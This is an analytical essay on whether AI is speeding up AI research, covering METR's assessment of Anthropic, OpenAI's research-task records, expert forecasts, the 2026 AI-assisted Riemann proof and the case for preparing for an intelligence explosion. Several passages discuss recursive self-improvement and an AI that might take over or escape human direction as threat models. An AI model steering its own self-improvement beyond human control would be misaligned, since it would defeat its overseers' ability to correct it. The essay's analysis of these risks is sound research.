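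Anthropic had made a more modest claim in its risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and systems. It also said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests. METR compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. By METR's own central figures, though, the increase due to AI since the baseline period is still less than twofold.

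METR confidently rules out one rival explanation for the acceleration, growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models), because that growth did not speed up. Compute growth may still explain much of the progress that was happening anyway.

But computing power has uses besides training. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic also needs it to run the models that write code, design experiments and analyse results. Every leading laboratory has enormously increased this use since METR's baseline period.

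Ball's point makes it harder to separate AI from computing power as causes. In the growth equation, AI research labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a company that runs the same model on ten times as many computers gets ten times the AI labour. AI would be doing the extra research, but a larger budget would have made it possible. METR could examine this because it saw Anthropic's spending on AI agents, but the public has no breakdown.

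Figures on the amount of code written are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates from this that AI coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's total output. As a rough illustration of his reasoning, if output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives twice the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, which is doubtful now that code is so easy to write. Some of his colleagues reject his conclusion.

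Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

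It isn't clear what such answers mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, which is that the tools are worth as much to the company as staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. If a twelvefold gain in that sense only doubled the pace of progress, something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, would have to be severely limiting research. It is at least as likely that people overestimate how much the tools help them.

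Controlled trials support that suspicion, though they are now old. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, which METR (2026) described in February, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. The later trial also missed some of the developers and tasks likely to benefit most, so the true gain may have been much larger. METR again warned that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

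METR's attribution therefore rests on ruling out faster growth in training compute, on what staff told it, and on the internal records it saw. Anthropic may have improved its data and ways of working at the same time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI is the most likely main cause of the acceleration by October 2026, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

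A few days before METR's report, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already met it. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking far ahead of its rivals and also has legal reasons to disclose risks, so the statement adds little to METR's evidence.

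### What OpenAI's research tasks show

The most specific sceptical case, Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, appeared in September, about two months before METR's report. It used figures that OpenAI had published about its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes, both over the first seven months of the year and in July alone.

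An 86% success rate is much too low for long projects that nobody supervises. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, and one failure ruins it, it succeeds only

0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22% of the time.

With twenty tasks, this falls to 5%. Agents can do better on real projects, because they can try again when they notice a mistake, but the figure gives some idea of why researchers still have to step in.

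Models had seemed much more independent on standard tests. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam used Epoch's rule of thumb to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra should manage tasks of about 11 hours. That is 44 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's records, though the tasks differ and the July records predate the model's release.

OpenAI's figures stayed flat for seven months while test scores rose, so the gap between tests and research seems to have widened. A constant gap would not matter for METR's conclusion, because performance on both could still improve at the same rate. The widening gap is the best reason to doubt that a doubling on Anthropic's index means a doubling in useful research ability. But researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which could keep the success rate flat even when the tasks take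 people the same time.

Naam and METR agree about autonomy but disagree about whether progress is accelerating. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay, summarises him as seeing no sign of acceleration yet. METR's later evidence, which includes unreleased models, counts against that claim at Anthropic.

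OpenAI has since reported a more capable system, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November it said this was the first model it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI was judging what the model can do, not measuring how much faster its own research has become.

### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. According to Noahpinion's summary, they also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is consistent with METR's report, because if a company triples its research spending and progress doubles, progress has accelerated even though each unit now costs 50% more. Some critics of the report similarly say that Anthropic's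 spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

Garicano and Imas's result makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but it can't rule one out by itself, because AI research labour may grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The rising price does suggest that much of today's acceleration depends on investors, who could stop paying.

METR reports no strong diminishing returns in what it saw at Anthropic. METR and the economists may be asking different questions, because a company can get less from each extra dollar and still have enough money and good ideas to keep accelerating for another year.

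### Whether the gains feed back

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what a weak loop can do. Suppose that some outside change, such as a larger budget, makes research 10% faster. The better AI that results makes it faster again by a fraction *g* of that 10%, the next improvement adds *g*² of it, and so on. The total is

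10% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10% / (1 − g).

If *g* is 0.5, the original 10% gain doubles to 20%. If *g* is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit and the loop sustains itself. On this model, a loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a *g* of 0.1 to 0.2, and the total gain reaches only 11% to 12.5%.

METR's findings are consistent with Naam's estimate but don't confirm it. Even with a weak loop, Anthropic could double its pace if it kept adding computers, staff and AI agents from outside. But if *g* is rising as models improve, an estimate from this year's data would soon be out of date.

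METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of possible limits changed several times during the assessment, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Even if that view is right, progress could stay at its new pace over the year rather than accelerate further.

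Ball calls what METR found "weak recursion", in which a technology helps make more of itself, as iron tools once helped people make more iron. He reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that plans and builds its successor on its own, and sees almost no evidence of that. Anthropic likewise wrote in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that AI was speeding up the company's work, but that a system able to design its own successor had not arrived and was not inevitable.

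Ball is right that people still direct the work, but this doesn't show that the loop is weak, because a loop can be self-sustaining without being autonomous. Progress can keep accelerating for a long time with people involved in every round, as long as each model speeds up their work by more than the last one did. A fully autonomous system could also stall if each successor it designed brought a smaller improvement than the one before.

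The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that autonomy could come suddenly. In mathematics, AI went from making elementary errors to producing major proofs within a few years, and he argues that AI research has similarly checkable results. An automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much in a week. But it would still have to wait for experiments to run. If a ten-week project consists of five weeks of thinking and coding and five weeks of running experiments, a researcher 50 times as fast would finish it in 5.1 weeks, or not quite twice as fast.

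Economists have begun to distinguish faster AI research from a feedback loop that sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR published in July 2026, models both how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to keep the acceleration going. The note predates METR's assessment and doesn't conflict with it, because a model of this kind can show which conditions would have to hold at a company but not whether they do.

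### Telling assistance from a self-sustaining loop

The evidence supports an acceleration at one company, on tasks with checkable answers, probably due mainly to AI assistance. It doesn't establish a feedback loop that would continue without growing outside investment, and a single one-year average couldn't establish one. If Anthropic's pace of progress jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, by October 2026 the company would have made as much progress as it would have in 1.9 years at the old rate. The total would be the same if the pace climbed steadily from 1.3 to 2.5 times the old rate. Halfway through the year, the two paths would differ by less than two months of progress at the old rate, a difference that could easily be too small to detect in noisy test scores.

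A better test would compare successive models inside Anthropic. The company could give each new model to half its research teams two months before the others, while keeping everyone's computing budget the same. If one model made the early teams 30% faster than its predecessor had, the next 15% and the one after that 7%, the gains would be shrinking, and the three together would make research only 1.6 times as fast. If every new model added 30% or more, that would be much stronger evidence of a loop that could sustain itself.

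The length of each round of self-improvement also needs measuring, from the day researchers start using a model to the day they start using the successor it helped them build. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A round could still take longer than the month or two between those models, because the company may have begun work on one before the previous one was ready to help.

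OpenAI could make its task records more informative by running the same set of research tasks with every new model, so that changes in what staff choose to hand over to the models don't affect the result. The set should include tasks without easily checked answers, such as choosing which of several experiments to fund. Evidence from outside the companies would help too. In August, Cunningham and his METR colleague Nate Rush looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, which don't depend on any company's own index.

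When METR's report came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks. The most useful addition would be the company's spending on staff, experiments and running AI agents over the same period. Another reading of the index would be much less useful, because a bigger budget and a stronger feedback loop can change its trend in the same way.

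## What forecasts and expert opinion can support

The records from Anthropic and OpenAI describe progress so far, but deciding how seriously to take superintelligence also requires some idea of how likely it is and when it might come. A weather forecaster's probabilities are easy to check, because it should rain on about 70% of the days when she forecast a 70% chance. Superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can check a probability for it this way, but people can check how other forecasts about AI have turned out.

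### Errors in both directions

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the American public's combined answers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2026. That year is nearly over and they have not been built, though one outcome can't refute a 50% forecast.

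Several recent forecasts were too cautious. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system did so in July 2025. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups between 20 April and 11 May 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both medians.

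These misses don't show how good superforecasters are overall, because people retell the surprising misses and forget the other forecasts. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. A fair test would include every question they forecast.

The record gives good reason to make the ranges of today's forecasts wide, but no simple rule for correcting them. The forecasts that came true late or not at all concerned general ability, and the ones that came true early concerned narrow tasks with a clear test of success. Chess is also a narrow task with a clear test, but Simon predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty.

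### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a group that questions researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It had 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023, so their answers are now about three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is smaller but more recent, and includes AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

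- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

| Who answered | Milestone | Year by which it is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
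| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 | AGI, assuming most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2028 |

The questions in the first two rows are almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so if AI can do every task, it can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps people picture a particular surgeon or plumber when they read "occupation" and something on a screen when they read "task". Whatever the reason, the survey did not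 measure a stable belief, since the forecast was 2047 with one wording and 2116 with the other.

AI Impacts also varies how it asks about dates. It gives some participants a year and asks for a probability, and gives others a probability and asks for a year. Someone with a settled view would give answers on the same curve either way. The answers are also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for it being able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out in between, so some revision was reasonable, but dates that move this far in a year can't be relied on to within a decade.

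The panel's date of 2050 depends on a condition that is easy to lose in a headline. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the dates apply only if they do. On that assumption, the experts' median forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives the chance without the assumption:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
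- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s instead of 2050. This is a rough calculation, since it combines median answers to separate questions. A footnote in the same write-up also describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The forecast for eight-hour tasks is easier to compare with a trend. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. Williams reports that the time horizon, measured at 50% reliability, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. If the 80% horizon grew at the slower of these rates, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' date of 2030 implies that they either expect a marked slowdown or don't realize how steep the trend is, but we can't tell which from the survey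 results alone.

### Opinion about an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a separate question from those milestones, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about it directly. It gave respondents an argument for an explosion and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance", and some 54% gave the argument at least roughly even odds, compared with 51% in 2016. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, but 30 years is ample time for superintelligence to arrive without an explosion.

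METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more exact question. It measures progress in effective compute, meaning how much more computing power a developer would need to match a new model using the old methods. If a model uses twice the computing power of its predecessor and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would mean progress at three times the earlier pace.

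Eight AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. So the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that good at research, and much less about how that would affect the pace of progress.

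The groups disagreed far more about the effects on the world. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap did not close even when participants assumed a tenfold acceleration. Some superforecasters doubted that even AGI would overcome the physical and technical barriers to such changes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. There were only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed these medians a good deal.

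For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly researchers at leading AI companies and universities. They counted a process as an intelligence explosion only if it became self-sustaining, with no need for people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Someone can worry about automated research without expecting an explosion, so the 20 responses don't show that those people expect one.

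The interviews by Field and colleagues also don't measure opinion across the field, because 157 of the 182 researchers they invited did not take part. If all 157 had disagreed with the 20, support would have been 11%, and if all had agreed, 97%. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to sort participants' positions on several questions. They acknowledge that the sample was not random and claim no consensus. The interviews are useful for the reasons participants gave, especially the distinction 15 of them drew between carrying out research and having good ideas for it.

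### Scenarios as forecasts

A scenario forecast describes a sequence of events instead of giving a single date, so readers can check the early steps before the later ones are due. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, wrote one in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. That is good evidence that Kokotajlo can read trends in AI, but the evidence would be stronger if someone had graded all the scenarios written that year, because people tend to remember the ones that came true.

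*AI 2027* is harder to grade because its intelligence explosion happens in 2027, but one earlier step can be compared with events. In the scenario, AI helps the fictional leading company improve its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply a similar gain by October. The two numbers measure different things, but on this point the scenario was at most several months early.

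The scenario's success so far is weak evidence about its next step. In 2026 people still run the research with AI's help, which a forecaster can predict by extending existing trends. In the scenario, AI then takes over the research and makes it many times faster. Whether that happens depends on how strong the feedback is and how short each round can get. Someone who expects weak feedback could have predicted the events of 2026 just as well. The earlier scenario has the same limitation, since it stops in 2026.

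### The mathematical results of 2026

In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October the company released hundreds more results. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude.

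Hardly anyone had expected a solution to the hypothesis so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on it. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao thought a solution to the hypothesis was unlikely before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

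### How far others have checked the proofs

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later, after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics.
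2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check matters because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would be worthless here. For the fourth check, two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. An error would have to get past all of these programs, so the result is about as certain as a proof can be when nobody has read all of it. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version, which would need its own certificate.

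According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, whose rules predate AI. Experts have come to understand the October proof of the weaker version, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

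The Navier–Stokes proof has less formal backing. Many people consider it credible, but nobody had formally recognised it by late November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People also dispute who deserves the credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem, and Buckmaster says OpenAI followed their route. Some accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which the company strongly denies. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own.

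### What the proofs imply about superintelligence

Wang, at Meta, sees the Riemann proof as the sign that superintelligence is arriving. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that the problem was harder than almost anything in other fields. He says those fields still need specialist knowledge and context, but that a lack of raw intelligence never held the models back.

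This assumes that intelligence is a single quantity and that the tasks people find hardest are also hardest for machines. OpenAI's task records fit that view poorly. Its models were still failing at some very short research jobs in the months when AI was setting records in mathematics, though newer models may do better. Understanding AI suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

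Yudkowsky makes a narrower and better argument. In posts quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says the methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, which unfortunately includes making better AI. He adds that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This strengthens the evidence, because nobody can say he picked the problem after seeing which ones AI could solve.

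But some tests take far more time and computing power than others. Volunteers checked 17 million lines of proof in about a day, whereas testing a new way of training a large model can take months and a great deal of computing power. The result is a good reason to expect rapid progress in AI research where tests are nearly as quick and need nearly as little computing power as a proof checker, but a weaker reason to expect it in choosing which long, compute-intensive experiments to run.

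The proof also had human direction. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising combination of ideas, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude went well beyond routine calculation, and a system that can do this has very probably passed the best humans in some kinds of mathematical work. Yates (2026) goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* and thinks AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest human mental endeavour. It remains unclear whether AI can choose a worthwhile direction on its own, since a specialist chose this one.

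De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Tao similarly said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the result. If they are right, mathematics has gained less than the headlines claimed. But superintelligence is a level of performance, and a machine that reliably finds truths would be no less capable because people can't follow them. The practical difficulty is in fields that have no equivalent of Lean. People can trust this proof without understanding it because independent programs can check it, but no such program exists for a government budget or a military plan.

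### Interests, incentives and few settled questions

Company leaders give some of the shortest timelines. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. His company benefits if investors believe this, which is a reason to discount the statement. But the prediction has a deadline, so readers will soon be able to check it.

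Universities have incentives too. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it. People who take the idea seriously may also leave universities for the companies, which would widen the divide without anyone changing their mind. Averaging the two groups' views doesn't remove these biases, because nobody knows whether they are equally large.

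The most serious weakness is that few questions have been settled. Good forecasters improve by finding out quickly when they were wrong, but they will have to wait decades to check a forecast about 2050. The questions that have been settled mostly concern test scores and mathematics, and forecasters who were right about those may not be right about how AI affects research, let alone the world. METR's question about a threefold acceleration will be settled by 2029 and should be much more informative.

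### What disagreement can show

Disagreement among informed people about whether an event will happen may still be a reason not to assign it a probability close to zero or one, because either extreme requires confidence that one side has nothing to contribute.

The pilot study's extreme events are a hard case for this inference, since the groups disagreed so much. Suppose the superforecasters say 0.5% and the experts 18%. A reader who trusts both groups equally gets about 9%. One who puts 95% of the weight on the superforecasters gets

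0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 18% ≈ 1.4%.

Giving the experts even a small weight nearly triples the superforecasters' figure. The inference therefore keeps the probability away from zero but leaves a sixfold range, and the surveys provide no basis for choosing the weights.

It also has limits. Disagreement is evidence only if people's opinions respond to evidence, and opinions about horoscopes generally don't. Opinions that people form together count for less than the same number of independent opinions, and participants in the interview study said their colleagues mostly thought as they did. Thorstad could add that an extraordinary claim needs evidence and that a believer's confidence is a poor substitute, which is right when the believer gives no reasons for it. But many of the people surveyed know the technology well and can point to measurements, so dismissing their views entirely would also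 need a strong argument.

Expert disagreement about whether AI will outperform most professionals by 2050 doesn't support the more detailed prediction of an intelligence explosion in a particular year followed by human extinction. Expert agreement also doesn't justify a probability near 0% or 100%. In October 2026, Tao and the forecasters broadly agreed that the Riemann hypothesis would not be resolved soon, but it was resolved the next month.

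In that small study, the more sceptical group gave a median probability of 8% that AI progress will triple its pace before 2029, and the more confident group gave 20%. Neither median supports dismissing a large acceleration or treating one as certain.

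## How much reflection and preparation is warranted now

How much evidence people need before responding to a possible danger depends on how burdensome the response is and how easily they can undo it if the danger never comes. A 20% chance of rain is reason enough to carry an umbrella but not to cancel a wedding. Likewise, knowing that there is an 8% or 20% chance that the pace of AI progress will triple isn't enough to decide what to do about it.

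### Thinking, preparing and restricting

The cheapest response is paying some researchers to work out what an intelligence explosion would involve and what would help. If one never happens, the world loses only the other work they would have done. Preparing means building something before anyone needs it, such as a trained inspectorate or a tested procedure for shutting down a training run. That costs more, and some of it may go to waste. Restrictions, such as those the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose, delay the benefits of AI along with the dangers, so they need much stronger evidence than a research grant does.

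There is a strong case for more thinking, because even the people who worry most worry about different things. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group he joined in October 2026, which was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The conditions included reducing weaknesses in computer security, understanding deeply how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity, and making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

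Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people imagined different outcomes. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, acting mainly through computers. It might run factories and robots but still reason in ways people can follow. Or it might think in concepts people can't grasp at all. Better computer security would help a good deal in the first case and perhaps very little in the last. He isn't sure anyone has thought much about which is likely, and a few years of research on that would cost almost nothing by the AI industry's standards.

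Preparation and restriction overlap. A government that builds the power to halt a training run restricts nobody until it uses that power. Opponents can reasonably reply that governments tend to use the powers they have, so a law that creates such a power should also specify what evidence would justify using it.

### The expected-value argument

The usual argument for preparing multiplies three quantities:

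most worth spending = chance of the loss × share of it that early work averts × value at stake

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scenario has a 2% chance and that early work would avert 1% of the loss. Then

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002,

so the work is worth up to 0.02% of the value at stake. If the scenario would destroy $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than a year of world output, that comes to $20 billion.

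The 2% has to be the chance of the loss, which is lower than the chance of an intelligence explosion because an explosion might end well. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 20% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, gets 2%. A sceptic who says 0.1% gets a limit of $1 billion, which would still pay for a lot of research. Believers and sceptics can therefore agree on a research programme even if they disagree about a ban.

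The 1% figure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. People argue about the probability of disaster, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much early work achieves. If early work achieves a hundredth as much as assumed, the limit falls from $20 billion to $200 million. Some work could do harm, for instance by showing reckless developers how to go faster, and then a higher chance of disaster makes the work more harmful. The formula also gives only an upper limit, because the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere, including harm from AI systems already in use.

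### When only enormous stakes sustain the case

The value at stake multiplies everything else, so a large enough disaster can make up for any probability above zero. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then raises the promised reward until it makes up for the tiny probability Pascal gives to his telling the truth, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

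Some arguments about superintelligence multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. Suppose that a project has one chance in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) of preventing human extinction, and that 10²⁰ people might live in the future. Its expected benefit is 100,000 lives, more than that of almost any charity. If the chance is 10⁻²⁵ instead, the expected benefit is a hundred-thousandth of one life. No evidence could distinguish these two probabilities, so the whole argument depends on a made-up number.

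The illustrative 2% case differs from the mugger's. Multiplying 2% by 1% gives a one in 5,000 chance that the early work prevents the loss. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about one in 8,500, and governments spend heavily to reduce it. A good test is whether the work is still worth doing when future generations are left out of the calculation. If a critic shows that 2% is far too high and a defender replies that the stakes are astronomical anyway, the defender has switched to the mugger's argument.

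High estimates of risk don't support the astronomical version either. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from the present century raises this to five. If the risk is only 1% a century, removing the present century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because at the higher risk a later disaster would probably have wiped out humanity soon anyway.

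A pessimist can avoid this by arguing that the danger is high now but will fall steeply later. It might fall this way if people survive an intelligence explosion, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Why waiting for proof can mean not preparing

If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, and clear evidence of a danger will come only one year before the danger itself, negotiators have to start four years before the evidence exists. If they wait for the evidence, no treaty will be in place when the danger arrives.

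Proof can also be slow to arrive. METR published its assessment of Anthropic about a year after the faster progress there began.

On its own, this reasoning would justify preparing for almost anything, since many imaginary dangers would also arrive without warning. The scenario still has to be likely enough to pass the expected-value test. Waiting also has an advantage, because later plans will fit the technology better.

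Splitting a project into a slow, cheap stage and a fast, expensive one can keep most of that advantage. Suppose designing and testing inspections of large data centres takes three years and $50 million, while employing the inspectors costs $1 billion a year. If a government does the design work now, it might need only six months to put inspectors in place, so it can wait for better evidence before hiring them.

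People who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive shouldn't plan for a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will have transformative effects and that people collectively need a portfolio of work that reflects this uncertainty. If transformative AI has a one-in-four chance of arriving within five years and a one-in-four chance of taking more than thirty, both emergency plans and training new researchers are worth paying for.

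### What to do early and what to leave for later

In 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set out five considerations that decide when work is most useful. The first is nearsightedness. People see distant problems dimly, so early work often aims at the wrong target. The rest favour starting early:

- Course setting is choosing a direction. A ship that is a few degrees off course needs a small correction at the start of a voyage and a large one near the end.
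- Self-improvement pays off over all the time that follows. Someone who spends the first of ten years learning to work 20% faster gets 10.8 years' worth of work done in the other nine.
- Growth compounds. If every researcher trains one more every three years, one person becomes eight within nine years.
- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to follow one another. Ten people can't finish a ten-year project in one year if each step depends on the last.

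Ord recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and leaving more of the research on particular risks for later. That decade is over. By his reasoning, anyone who thinks transformative AI could arrive within ten years should have moved much of their effort to direct work.

Bostrom ends *Superintelligence* with a similar argument, which he calls philosophy with a deadline. He says a discovery is worth only what people gain from having it earlier than they otherwise would. If a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, the benefit would have been about six years' use of the result, since Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026. Bostrom concludes that thinkers should leave the eternal questions to more capable successors and work on whatever people need to know before an intelligence explosion. This is sensible if the successors arrive, but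 if AI stalls at its present level, philosophers who followed the advice will have neglected their best questions for decades.

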